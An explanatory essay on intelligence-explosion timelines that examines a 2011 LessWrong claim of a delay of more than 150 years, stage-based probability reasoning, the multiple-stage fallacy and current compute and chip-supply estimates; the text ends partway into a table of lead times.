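# Could an intelligence explosion happen within 150 years? The stages that might delay it

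## The claim of a 150-year delay and where it comes from

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems that improve AI compress years of AI progress into months or less. One view is that an explosion can happen and would transform the world, but is more than 150 years away because other things must come first. The figure comes from a November 2011 exchange on an internet forum, and the person who defended the long delay there was making a narrower claim than readers might infer from the number alone.

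### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good set out the basic argument in the 1960s. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, was mostly concerned with a theory of how the brain works, and expected the first such machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry. The argument about explosions is short and has three steps:

1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it can far outdo any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
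2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design better ones again, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

Good concluded that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", so long as it was docile enough to explain how people could keep it under control. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers spelled out the third step. If humans design a machine that is better at design than they are, it can design something better than anything humans can design. Since humans designed the machine itself, it can design a machine better than itself, and that successor can do the same, and so on.

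The argument sets no timescale for these steps. A LessWrong commenter called antigonus illustrated this with IQs. An AI with an IQ of 180 may be far better than a human at building one with an IQ of 190, and still take longer to do it than humans took to build the first AI. Whether each round is faster than the last depends on the returns to research effort, which a later section covers. According to Chalmers, Good had the year 2000 in mind. That forecast was wrong, but the argument didn't depend on it.

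Good wrote of machines designing machines. Modern AI has more parts than that, and Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, distinguish three feedback loops that could drive an explosion:

- **Software.** AI improves the algorithms and data that go into training AI, along with the techniques for getting more out of a model after training.
- **Chip technology.** AI takes over the research and design work of firms such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, so that the same factories turn out better chips.
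- **Chip production.** AI and robots build and run more chip factories, starting with the mining of raw materials.

The loops run at different speeds. Training a new leading model takes about three months, getting a new chip technology into factories and printing a stock of chips takes many months, and building a factory takes years. Davidson and colleagues think an explosion might need only the software loop, the software loop and better chips, or all three loops. If software is enough, an explosion could happen before the world is full of robot-built chip factories, and might lead to them.

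### The 2011 page

On 22 November 2011, Luke Muehlhauser of the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, asked for objections to the idea of an intelligence explosion. Muehlhauser posted the request under the name lukeprog on LessWrong, a forum whose members had been arguing about advanced AI for some years. *Criticisms of intelligence explosion* (lukeprog, 2011) split the subject into three claims: that an intelligence explosion is plausible, that one is likely within the next 150 years, and that it would have a massive impact on civilization.

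Muehlhauser gave no reason for choosing 150 years. It looks like a generous outer limit, like that of Chalmers, who a year earlier had stretched the usual "within decades" to "within centuries" to keep the argument conservative. The objections that Muehlhauser gathered also had little to do with the date. The physicist David Deutsch saw no reason to single out AI when the world already has billions of human minds. Jeff Hawkins, a computer designer turned brain theorist, argued that intelligence comes from experience and training, which take time even for a machine. The economist Robin Hanson doubted that any small set of insights could improve all of a mind's abilities. Only one entry directly addressed the second claim, a remark by the computer engineer Gordon Bell that humanity would destroy itself first. Readers were not impressed, and one called the collection the kid version of a page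 of criticisms and asked where the good arguments were.

The argument for a delay of more than 150 years comes from a reply by an account that now shows only as "anonymous". The writer accepted the first and third claims but, on the second, doubted that anyone would agree to let an explosion go ahead without "important intervening stages that are likely to last for longer than 150 years".

In context, this is a prediction about whether people would consent to a superintelligent machine being switched on. At the time, the best-known plan on LessWrong for making such a machine safe was Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, in which an AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster, and then act on the answer. The anonymous author saw no other workable plan and did not trust fallible programmers with this one. If someone seemed about to switch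 such a machine on, the author expected to be among the people with pitchforks. The stages the comment referred to were therefore restraint and, probably, a long effort to raise human intelligence first.

The author never argued that machines would be incapable of an explosion for 150 years. A later comment in the same thread strongly suggests that the author thought they could be capable sooner. It described the worst state of affairs as one in which nobody recognised the prospect of an explosion until it was too late, and someone who thought the technology was 150 years away would hardly have worried about that. The author also never estimated how long any one stage would take. The number 150 was already in Muehlhauser's second claim, and the reply only said that the explosion would come later than that.

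A technical version of the claim gives a similar date for different reasons. It holds that much better hardware has to come first, then software able to do research, then a society that has adapted to both, and that each of these takes decades or longer. People were making parts of this argument at the time. Another commenter on Muehlhauser's page objected that AI had made little progress toward cross-domain intelligence and that researchers had no promising approach to it. Chalmers held that software was the biggest bottleneck and that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. Yet he put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one half, so believing that the software stage would be hard did not by itself lead to predicting a 150-year delay.

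The complaint about cross-domain intelligence looks weaker now than when it was made. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research group Forethought, notes that the best language models of 2019 were barely coherent. By early 2023, the best models could answer questions with more general knowledge than any living person, though they did little better than chance on hard science questions. By 2025, when the paper appeared, the best models outscored experts with doctorates on those science questions.

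The two versions need different evidence. The time it takes to build a chip factory has no bearing on whether voters would tolerate a superintelligent machine, and a treaty against building one would not make the algorithms harder to find. Social adaptation is relevant to both versions. An explosion does not obviously require a society that is ready for it, but slow adaptation could still delay one. It could do so for technical reasons, by depriving the feedback loops of money, electricity or factories. It could also do so because people insist on being ready first, which is related to the anonymous author's point about consent.

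A commenter called Shmi objected on lukeprog's page that a prediction reaching decades ahead, without milestones to check it by, is no better than "a wild guess". Shmi recalled a 1966 radio documentary about life in the year 2000 that predicted control of the weather and a working week of a day or two. Another user, magfrump, replied with a list of possible milestones for AI, including original and valuable work such as automated proofs, answering questions in ordinary language, programs that fix bugs, and exactly emulating a simple worm. Shmi still guessed that unrelated pieces would come together without warning, so that AGI (AI that matches skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work) would "sneak up on us".

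Magfrump had the stronger argument, at least in hindsight. Language models now answer ordinary questions, repair code and prove new theorems, so a person who had kept the list since 2011 would have had evidence to update on. But Shmi's standard is fair, and it applies to late dates as much as to early ones. The prediction "not for 150 years" also spans decades, and the anonymous author attached no milestones to it.

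### Speed bumps and accelerators

In the same period, Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, a colleague at the Singularity Institute, were writing a fuller case for taking the prospect seriously. Their chapter, "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import", was available as a preprint by the end of March 2012. It is useful to read alongside the 2011 page because Muehlhauser and Salamon, who thought AI fairly likely this century, made their own list of what might delay it.

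They named four "speed bumps". Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, might end. Researchers might use up the easy discoveries. Society might collapse. People might not want to build AI, and might even actively prevent it. They also gave a longer list of accelerators: more hardware, better algorithms, massive datasets, progress in psychology and neuroscience, faster science in general, and the incentives to profit from AI or to build it first.

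The first two speed bumps belong to the technical version of the delay. The fourth is a milder form of the anonymous author's objection. The anonymous author thought it decisive, but Muehlhauser and Salamon treated it as one of several risks to the schedule.

In the discussion under Muehlhauser's *Draft of Muehlhauser & Salamon, ‘Intelligence Explosion’*, a newcomer to the subject could not see how the conclusion, a "significant probability" of AI this century, followed from the lists. Another reader wanted a full probability distribution over dates. A third noticed that the evidence for massive datasets was Kryder's law, the steady growth of disk capacity, and asked who was going to create useful data to fill the disks. The text of the internet turned out to be a large part of the answer. The first two complaints are fair. Muehlhauser and Salamon gave the direction of each influence without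 its size, so their lists cannot yield a date, and neither can the anonymous author's unnamed stages.

### Onset, duration and permission

Much of the confusion in these exchanges comes from failing to separate when an explosion begins from how long it takes. People disagree even about when it begins. One critic of the Muehlhauser and Salamon draft insisted that the explosion had been under way for thousands of years, since people have long used their tools to make better tools. The critic argued that a nuclear explosion starts when the bomb reaches critical mass, not when the casing shatters. By that definition, the intelligence explosion has already begun, which settles whether one could begin within 150 years.

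An example shows why the usage is unhelpful. In *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group post on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, Katja Grace (2014) imagined that Google makes its search engine 10% faster at finding things. Google's staff spend perhaps 0.5% of their working hours searching the web, so the company saves about 0.05% of its time and makes its next improvement about 1.0005 times as fast. This feedback is real but far too small to notice. It becomes important near what Bostrom calls the crossover, the point past which a system's own work contributes more to its improvement than everyone else's work does. The onset that matters here is near that point, when AI contributes enough to AI research to compress years of progress into months.

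Duration is the time from there to the end of the process. Bostrom measured something close to it, the passage from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence, and sorted the possibilities into a slow takeoff of decades or centuries, a moderate one of months or years, and a fast one of minutes to days. The model behind this is a ratio:

$$\text{rate of change in intelligence} = \frac{\text{optimization power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

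Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom expected effort to increase as AI began to contribute, and thought recalcitrance would probably fall, so he considered a moderate or fast takeoff more likely than a slow one. Grace set out the argument step by step and did not think it succeeded. Davidson and colleagues now consider a takeoff of minutes or days very unlikely, because computing power is limited and new models take months to train.

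None of this settles when an intelligence explosion would start. A person can believe that it would be over in a few months and also that it will not begin before the 2200s. It might also begin soon but move slowly at first. In one scenario that Davidson and colleagues find fairly plausible, an explosion that needs all three loops starts at about the pace of AI progress in 2020 to 2024 and becomes extremely fast only later. The claim of a 150-year delay is about when an explosion starts, so evidence that it would be slow supports the claim only if the slowness also delays the start.

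People might prevent an intelligence explosion even if one is possible. Chalmers allowed for this by adding "absent defeaters" to every premise of his argument, where a defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Some defeaters are situational, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of resources. Others are motivational, such as people not wanting to build the machines or stopping one another from doing so. Like the anonymous author, Chalmers thought motivational defeaters were the most likely to block an explosion. But he found it far from obvious that any defeater would appear, or that prevention could last indefinitely, while the anonymous author's claim requires prevention to last more than 150 years.

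The anonymous author's 150 years, counted from Muehlhauser's page of November 2011, end in November 2161. As of December 2026, about a tenth of that time has passed. Someone who says now that an explosion is 150 years off is moving the date to 2176, and has to explain why the intervening stages are no nearer to completion than they were in 2011.

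## How a list of stages becomes a date

A list of stages that must precede an intelligence explosion gives a date only if we also specify how long each stage takes and how the stages depend on one another. The easiest way to get to 150 years is to add three stages of 50 years each. That sum is right only if an explosion requires every stage, each stage starts only after the previous one ends, and finishing one stage does not shorten the next.

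Any of these assumptions can fail. A stage that turns out to be unnecessary takes its 50 years with it. Engineers can build chip factories while other people work on algorithms, and if all three stages start together, the wait is 50 years. Progress in one stage can also speed up another, as when better chips make software experiments cheaper. Suppose that every completed stage triples the speed of all later work. The stages then take

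$$50 + \frac{50}{3} + \frac{50}{9} \approx 72 \text{ years.}$$

The stages that the anonymous author probably had in mind in 2011 were restraint and a long effort to raise human intelligence. These do not fit a strict sequence well, because they would happen at the same time, with the restraint meant to leave time for the enhancement. If the enhancement worked, smarter people would presumably get through the remaining work faster.

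### Stages of uncertain length

A stage expected to last 50 years could turn out shorter or longer. A simple way to allow for this is to assume that the stage has a 1 in 50 chance of ending each year, however long it has already lasted. Its length then follows an exponential distribution. The average is 50 years, but half of such stages would end within 35 years, and about one in seven would last more than a century.

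Take three of these in a row, with independent lengths. Stages finish at an average rate of one per 50 years, so the expected number of completions in 150 years is three. The total wait, T, is longer than 150 years only if the actual number of completions is zero, one or two. The Poisson formula for random events gives the chance of each, and those are the three terms in the bracket:

$$P(T \le 150) = 1 - e^{-3}\left(1 + 3 + \frac{3^2}{2}\right) \approx 1 - 0.42 = 0.58$$

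Three stages that average 50 years each, or 150 years in total, would still finish within 150 years about 58% of the time. There is an even chance that they finish within 134 years, which is less than the average because a stage can overrun by a century or more but can't finish more than 50 years ahead of its average. For a 90% chance that the wait exceeds 150 years, the stages would have to average about 136 years each, or just over 400 years in total.

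The same calculation works for the other two arrangements:

| How the three stages fit together | Total if each takes exactly 50 years | Average total if lengths vary | Chance of finishing within 150 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One after another | 150 years | 150 years | 58% |
| All at once | 50 years | 92 years | 86% |
| One after another, each tripling later speed | 72 years | 72 years | 92% |

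Uncertainty hurts the parallel case most, because an explosion would have to wait for whichever stage turned out slowest.

The lengths of the stages might also be correlated. A long economic slump could lengthen every stage, and a good decade could shorten them all. This does not strengthen the case for a late date. In the extreme case where the three sequential stages always have the same length as one another, the average total is still 150 years, but the chance of finishing within that time rises to 63%.

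### Yearly chances

We can also state a claim about timing as an annual hazard, the chance that an explosion begins in a given year if it hasn't begun already. If the hazard h is the same every year, the chance of getting through 150 years without an explosion is (1 − h)¹⁵⁰. That chance is one half when h is about 0.46%. People who say "not for 150 years" usually mean they are more than 50% confident. For 90% confidence, the hazard would have to stay at about 0.07% a year, or one chance in 1,400, for all 150 years.

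An even chance of onset within 24 years means a hazard of about 2.8% a year. At that rate, the chance that an explosion has not begun after 150 years is about 1%. Someone who expects an explosion fairly soon but also gives real weight to a delay of centuries must think the hazard will fall. They might think, for example, that if current methods fail there is nothing to replace them, or that a ban would be permanent once governments agreed on it.

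The absence of an explosion between 2011 and 2026 is only weak evidence about which hazard is right. The chance of fifteen years without one was 93% under the lower hazard (0.46% a year) and 65% under the higher one (2.8% a year). This favours the lower hazard, and so the late date, by a factor of 1.4.

Years without an intelligence explosion are even weaker evidence about its date if it depends on a series of stages. A constant hazard means the explosion could happen at any moment, whereas with three sequential stages the hazard starts at zero and rises as they finish. In the example with 50-year averages, it is about 0.07% a year after 15 years, 0.4% after 50 and 1.1% after 150. We should expect a long quiet period at the start whichever date is right, so it is more useful to look at how far the stages have progressed.

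### Ten steps to 2043

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) makes the fullest argument by stages, though about a nearer date. It was written for a contest run by the foundation Open Philanthropy, whose judges' estimates of the chance of AGI by 2043 ranged from about 10% to about 45%. Ted Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI, and Ari Allyn-Feuer was in charge of AI products at the drug company GSK. Both thought AGI was likely to arrive eventually.

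They set a demanding target. They defined "transformative AGI" as AI that does nearly all economically and strategically valuable work for $25 an hour or less, including training and robot bodies, and is already used on a large scale. An AI as intelligent as a human that wrote well-cited scientific papers would not count if it cost too much to run.

One forecast divides the path into ten steps. Each step's probability is the chance that it succeeds by the deadline, given that the earlier steps do.

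| Step | By 2043 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| People invent algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 85% |
| People find a way for AGIs to learn faster than humans | 40% | not needed |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 75% |
| People invent cheap, good robots and make them at scale | 60% | 90% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 99% |
| Human regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 90% |
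| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | 95% |
| Wars do not derail progress | 70% | 90% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | 95% |
| Severe depressions do not derail progress | 95% | 98% |
| **All ten** | **0.4%** | **41%** |

The first five steps are technical, and multiplying their probabilities gives a 1.1% chance of completing them all by 2043. The chance of also avoiding all five kinds of derailment is about 38%, which lowers the total to 0.4%.

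For the algorithms, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders looked at tasks that ought to be much easier than AGI. Biologists have mapped the connections between all 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans*, yet after a decade of work nobody could get a simulated worm to crawl or eat. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also collected 31 predictions about self-driving cars, going back to 1940. Of these, 27 had turned out too optimistic and the other four had not yet come due. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, and six years later there was a worldwide shortage.

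Their second step is based on how people learn, by trying something, seeing what happens and trying again. An AI chef that learned this way could bake a hundred soufflés one after another no faster than a human chef. A human professional needs 20 to 30 years of such practice. So even if the right algorithms and hardware existed by 2043, artificial chemists and lawyers might not be ready until 2073, unless somebody found a way to train them in parallel, in simulation or from recordings.

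The least likely step is getting the price of running an AGI down to $25 an hour. They estimated that the human brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 operations a second, near the top of the published range. On 2023 chips, an AI that needed as much computation would have cost between $250,000 and $2.5 million an hour to run. The price would have to fall by about five factors of ten, and they expected better hardware to provide only one or two. The rest would have to come from AGI needing much less computation than a brain. They had little idea how much it would need, so they divided the possibilities into ten bands and gave each a 10% chance. Each band covers a factor of ten, except the open-ended ones at the top and bottom. They gave the step a 16% chance overall, and around ten of those percentage points come from the lowest band alone, so the estimate rests mostly on a guess about how little computation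 AGI will need.

The remaining estimates are simpler. A robot body that costs $200,000 and lasts 20,000 hours costs $10 an hour, and they estimated that the world might need 40 million such robots a year. They assumed a 0.5% chance of a depression each year, or about 10% over two decades, and that half of those depressions would do enough damage to cause a delay, which leaves a 95% chance of avoiding one. They put the chance of avoiding a delay from wars at 70%, mainly because they worried that China would invade Taiwan and that the resulting sanctions would shut down most of the world's production of AI chips.

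Transformative AGI in this sense differs from the onset of an intelligence explosion. If software alone can drive an explosion, the steps for robots and for chips and power are unnecessary, and the probability for 2043 rises from 0.4% to 1.4%. It might also be worth paying far more than $25 an hour to run an AI researcher, since a good human researcher costs more than that. Removing the price limit as well raises the probability to 9%. Treating the two software steps as certain raises it to 38%, which is the chance of avoiding derailment.

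Allyn-Feuer and Sanders would not have accepted these changes as a forecast of an explosion. They doubted that AI would speed up research much if it was expensive or only about as clever as people. Millions of clever people already exist and few work on AI or chips, so they thought the limit was how much anyone will spend. They also pointed out that steam engines made it cheaper to mine coal for steam engines, and that computers help to design better computers, but neither led to runaway progress. Their low figure therefore depends partly on the third assumption behind the 150-year sum, that early progress won't shorten the later stages much.

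### The steps since 2023

Three and a half years later, some of the steps look different, and the price of AI has changed most. The cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling roughly ten-fold a year, and at that rate a 100,000-fold drop would take about five years. Doing well on a benchmark is not the same as doing a job, and there was no AGI in 2023 whose price anyone could track. But the speed of the fall is still informative. The price-performance of chips had been improving by only about 27% a year, so most of the saving must come from somewhere else, presumably from models that do the same work with less computation. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders considered this by far the most likely route to cheap AGI.

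Chip production has also grown quickly. They worked from Nvidia data-centre sales of about $4 billion a quarter. In the quarter that ended in October 2025, those sales were about $51 billion, roughly 13 times as much, although higher prices per chip account for part of the increase. They thought the world might need between 3.5 and 10,000 times the silicon wafer output of early 2023, assuming chips a hundred times more cost-effective than those of 2023. Production may well have passed the bottom of that range, but it is far below the top.

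The estimate for the learning step now looks too pessimistic for desk work, since language models reached expert level on hard science questions after months of training rather than decades of practice. Physical work is less clear. Car makers have tried out humanoid robots in their factories, which is progress on ability but doesn't show whether manufacturers could make 40 million robots a year.

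No war, pandemic or depression has derailed AI so far. This isn't strong evidence that none will, since less than a fifth of the period to 2043 has passed and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected the risks of war and regulation to rise as AGI got closer.

### The same steps over a longer period

A long list of steps usually has a low probability of being completed unless each step is close to certain. The chance that all ten steps succeed is 0.6% if each has a 60% chance, 60% if each has a 95% chance, and 90% if each has a 99% chance. Most steps become more likely to succeed when there is more time.

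The right-hand column of the table shows how the estimates change when the deadline is 2100. With nearly eighty years, there is time to train AGIs slowly, so the second step is unnecessary. The step for chips and power goes from 46% to 99%, because by 2100 people can mass-produce almost anything they can manufacture at all. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders compared doubts on this point to arguing in 1880 that it would be too hard to put a car in every home. A war or a pandemic could stop AI development for decades and still leave enough time, so it would matter only if it left people permanently unable to build AGI or no longer interested in doing so.

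Their figures, which stop at 2100, imply a hazard of about 0.02% a year up to 2043 and an average of about 0.9% a year after that. If the later rate continued, the chance of transformative AGI by November 2161, when the anonymous author's 150 years run out, would be about two in three. That could be too high, because some of the doubt left in 2100 may be about whether transformative AGI is possible at all, and waiting longer would not remove that doubt. Still, extended this way, the most thorough case for a low probability by 2043 implies that transformative AGI is more likely than not by the 2160s.

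Few stages could still be holding up an intelligence explosion after 150 years. Such a stage would have to be something that might never happen, or something that people keep refusing to do. Being slow, expensive or difficult to organise wouldn't be enough.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky thought people should avoid this style of reasoning altogether and named the problem in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* (2016). His main example was a 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave each stage a 50% chance, which comes to about 2% overall. Yudkowsky noted that Trump then got through the first four. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of getting through the last two, while prediction markets were giving Trump 74%, and he went on to win the nomination.

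Silver's mistake, on this account, was to give the later stages the odds they seemed to have at the start. A candidate who has passed four tests is probably stronger than anyone thought, and so more likely to pass the fifth. The same can happen with technology. If two steps each have a 50% chance but succeed or fail for the same underlying reason, the chance of both is close to 50%, not 25%. In March 2016 Jeff Kaufman, in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, quoted this as the first of three faults Yudkowsky had identified. Kaufman had a personal interest, because Yudkowsky's most scathing example was Kaufman's own stage-by-stage estimate of the odds that cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) would work.

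People are also reluctant to give high probabilities. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, an encyclopedia entry on the idea, points out that the market's odds on Trump implied something like an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and then a 90% chance of getting through the convention. Without a market to support it, the 90% would have sounded overconfident. Small amounts of caution compound over a long list. If the true chance of each of ten steps is 95% and a careful forecaster says 85%, the estimated chance of all ten happening falls from about 60% to about 20%.

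The result also depends on how many steps the forecaster chooses to list. Michael Nielsen's *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?* uses only three factors to estimate the chance of a singularity within 100 years, starting with the chance of human-level AI in that time. If each factor is 60%, three give 22% and ten give 0.6%. Multiplying is valid, because the chance that several things all happen is the product of their conditional probabilities. The estimate goes wrong when some steps turn out to be optional, or when forecasters did not condition each probability on the earlier steps succeeding.

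Allyn-Feuer and Sanders knew about Silver's forecast and discussed in their paper whether their own method was a trick. They argued that they had used conditional probabilities. They expected people in a world on course for AGI to build chip factories and power stations far faster than today, but they also expected greater risks of war, regulation and engineered pandemics. They had kept the steps general to allow for other routes, so no step required a particular algorithm. Their only firm assumption was that the AI would run on silicon transistors, and they had a lot of evidence about how long it takes to replace a chip technology. They also offered the 41% for 2100 as proof that the method could produce a high number. Anyone who thought a step unnecessary could set it to 100%, and anyone who thought several steps would succeed or fail together could keep the least likely one and set the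 others to 100%.

This is a good answer to the charge that they had repeated Silver's mistake, but it works less well against the other two charges. They made it a principle to avoid extreme confidence unless something like a law of physics justified it, and said they found it hard to feel anywhere near 100% sure about pandemics. That is a sensible habit for a single forecast, but when ten forecasts are multiplied together, any underestimates compound. They discounted most heavily the route in which early, expensive AI helps to make its successors cheap. They considered this route and gave reasons for thinking the effect would be small, but if they were wrong, several of their steps would become more likely together.

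### Many conditions or many routes

The same disagreement had come up in 2011. In the comments on the page where the 150-year claim first appeared, a user called XiXiDu claimed to have better criticisms than those of the famous technologists lukeprog had quoted, and linked to some. One of these, *Is an Intelligence Explosion a Disjunctive or Conjunctive Event?* (XiXiDu, 2011), disputed a passage from the draft by Muehlhauser and Salamon, which said that an explosion might be fairly likely because, like the evolution of eyes, it could come about "through many different paths". An event like that is disjunctive, meaning that any one of several things is enough to bring it about. XiXiDu thought the case for danger from an explosion was conjunctive, meaning that many things had to be true at once.

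XiXiDu gave the example of predicting that Mary will buy something at the supermarket. This sounds likely, since she might be hungry or thirsty, or need a new coffee machine. But she also has to have money, and the shop has to be open. XiXiDu thought phrases such as "artificial general intelligence" and "explosive recursive self-improvement" hid many conditions that must all be met, and that a precise definition would reveal them. XiXiDu also quoted Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who thought the usefulness of the Singularity Institute's work depended on many questionable things all being true, though he admitted that any prediction can be rephrased to sound like a product of indefinitely many conditions.

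The best reply was that this is a false dichotomy, because any combination of conditions can be written either as a list of requirements that each have alternatives or as a list of alternatives that each have requirements. Another reader complained that XiXiDu had shown only that an explosion might be conjunctive, without saying what the conditions were. XiXiDu tried to list them in a later post, *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving*, but that post aimed to judge whether the Singularity Institute was a good charity, and its premises had no dates.

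Arguments from many routes can go wrong in the same way as arguments from many stages, as *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out. Ten independent routes with a 10% chance each give a 65% chance that at least one succeeds, so someone can make an event look likely just by listing more routes. But if the ten routes are versions of the same idea and would all fail together, they make the event little more likely than one route would.

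In practice an explosion has features of both kinds, as *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* says of disasters in general. It needs enough computing power and software that can do research, but there may be several ways to get the software. Three necessary stages with one 50% route each give a 12.5% chance of success, but if each stage has three independent 50% routes, the chance rises to 67%. A long delay is therefore plausible if the stages are necessary and each has very few routes.

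Preventing an explosion, by contrast, requires every group capable of starting one to hold back every year. One reply to the anonymous author in 2011 was that a single leak or theft of the code would defeat a ban. Suppose ten groups could each start an explosion, and each has a 0.1% chance of doing so in a given year. The combined chance is then about 1% a year, and the chance that they all hold back for 150 years is 22%.

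## Hardware: chips, power, factories and robots

The simplest technical reason to expect a long delay is that an explosion might need computers that nobody has built yet. In the comments on lukeprog's page, one user estimated the cost and power use of a computer that could match the human brain. The lowest estimate the user had seen for the brain was 38 petaflops, or 38 million billion arithmetic operations a second. Computing power then cost at least $1.80 per gigaflops (a billion operations a second), so the machine would cost just under $70 million. The best computers managed about 2 gigaflops per watt, so it would draw 19 megawatts, compared with the 10 watts the user assumed for a brain.

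The user was replying to someone who imagined a thousand machine minds for every person on Earth. The user expected the cost of electricity to rule that out.

### A brain's worth of computing today

Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip, is still the standard unit for measuring AI hardware. It sold for about $34,000, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, a guide from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks the inputs to AI. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* lists the chip's rated speed as 1,979 trillion operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic. Nineteen H100s provide 38 petaflops and cost about $650,000.

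Chips also need servers, buildings and cooling. Epoch AI lists a data center that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, with computing power equivalent to about 700,000 H100s. It has a capital cost of $35 billion and draws 1.1 gigawatts, or $50,000 and 1.6 kilowatts per H100 equivalent. At those rates, the 38-petaflop brain costs a little under $1 million and draws 30 kilowatts. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity costs $3 an hour, compared with $1,900 an hour in 2011.

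Some of this improvement comes from using shorter numbers. The 2011 prices almost certainly referred to 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic, and halving the number of bits roughly doubles a chip's speed. The switch to 8 bits therefore accounts for a factor of four to eight. It is fair to count this saving, since AI models work well with 8-bit numbers. But chip makers can't repeat it many times, because the common formats are already down to 8 or 4 bits.

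The brain's computing power is much less certain than the price of the chips. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* uses 10^15 operations a second. Another commenter on the 2011 page put the upper limit at 10^18, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated 10^20 to 10^21. The table shows what each figure implies at the New Carlisle rates. The last column divides OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2025 by the amount needed for one brain. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at that time.

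| Operations a second | Cost of one brain | Power | Brains on OpenAI's chips at full rated speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | $25,000 | 0.8 kW | 3.4 million |
| 3.8 × 10^16 (the 2011 comment) | $960,000 | 30 kW | 91,000 |
| 10^18 | $25 million | 0.8 MW | 3,400 |
| 10^20 | $2.5 billion | 79 MW | 34 |
| 10^21 | $25 billion | 790 MW | 3 |

The hardware for a human-level mind costs somewhere between as much as a car and as much as a large nuclear power station, and at the high end it uses most of such a station's output. If AI needs as much computation as the highest estimates for a brain, the hardware stage is not yet complete. But an AI doesn't have to copy the brain, and current models give a more direct way to estimate what the chips can do.

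### How many researchers the existing chips could run

Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or parts of words. In late 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's chips could produce about 19 trillion tokens a day, and converted this to an equivalent number of human workers in two ways. The first uses the speed of human thought, roughly 380 words a minute or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, and gives 80 million workers. The second uses the number of tokens GPT-5 used on software tasks that take a person an hour, between 100,000 and 1 million, and gives between 2.4 million and 24 million workers. Combining the methods gave a central estimate of 7 million, with a 90% range from 400,000 to about 300 million.

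A calculation that assumes the brain performs 10^15 operations a second gave about 100,000 workers on the same hardware. This is far below the 3.4 million in the table because OpenAI used less than half of its chips to run models, and chips running models reach only 5% to 30% of their rated speed.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) made a similar estimate for AI research in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* They assumed that OpenAI's output was 10^13 tokens a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models had produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the daily output by the tokens per run gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million if the estimate is off by up to a factor of ten, compared with the thousands of human researchers that leading AI companies employ.

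These figures depend on the assumption that an AI as good as a top researcher would need about as much computation as today's models. It might well need more, but even if it needed 100 times as much for a day's work, one developer could still run between 20,000 and 2 million of them. The figures also leave out the chips needed for experiments, and they aren't evidence that AI can do the research at all. But they make it hard to argue that there are too few chips to run a large automated workforce.

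Training the first such AI could be the more serious hardware problem. Davidson and colleagues consider a case in which training an AI at the level of the best humans takes 10^29 operations, about 100,000 times as many as they think a human needs to learn. If the chips reached 40% of their rated speed, training the AI in three months would require about 16 million H100s, roughly as many as were running worldwide at the end of 2025.

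OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. If that growth continued, the company would have the equivalent of 16 million H100s in the second half of 2027. It could not use them all for a single training run, so 2028 or 2029 is a more realistic date for a run of that size. If the run needed ten times as much computing power, it would be delayed by less than two more years at the same rate of growth, though the growth may not last that long.

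### Supply and its growth

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 chip makers had sold AI chips equal to about 20 million H100s, triple the total a year earlier. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* puts average growth since 2022 at 3.3-fold a year. According to Epoch AI, the capacity added each quarter has grown more slowly since 2024, at about 2.5-fold a year. Even so, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that in the third quarter of 2026 Broadcom alone shipped Google-designed chips equal to 2 million H100s, about a tenth of what had been sold worldwide by the end of 2025.

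This growth can't go on for long without a much bigger economy. Spending on AI chips and data centers is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. For now, the leading developers can grow faster than the industry by taking a larger share of its chips, but Epoch AI expects that they could exhaust most of this advantage within a few years. After that, quadrupling their computing power every year would require total spending to more than double annually, which would be feasible only if AI was already speeding up economic growth dramatically. Otherwise, computing power would grow more slowly. It would still grow even if spending stayed flat, because developers would add chips every year and each generation provides more computing power per dollar.

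### Lead times

The table gives typical lead times for the main steps. It assumes that software progress alone can drive an explosion.

| Step | Typical lead time | Effect |
|---|---|---|
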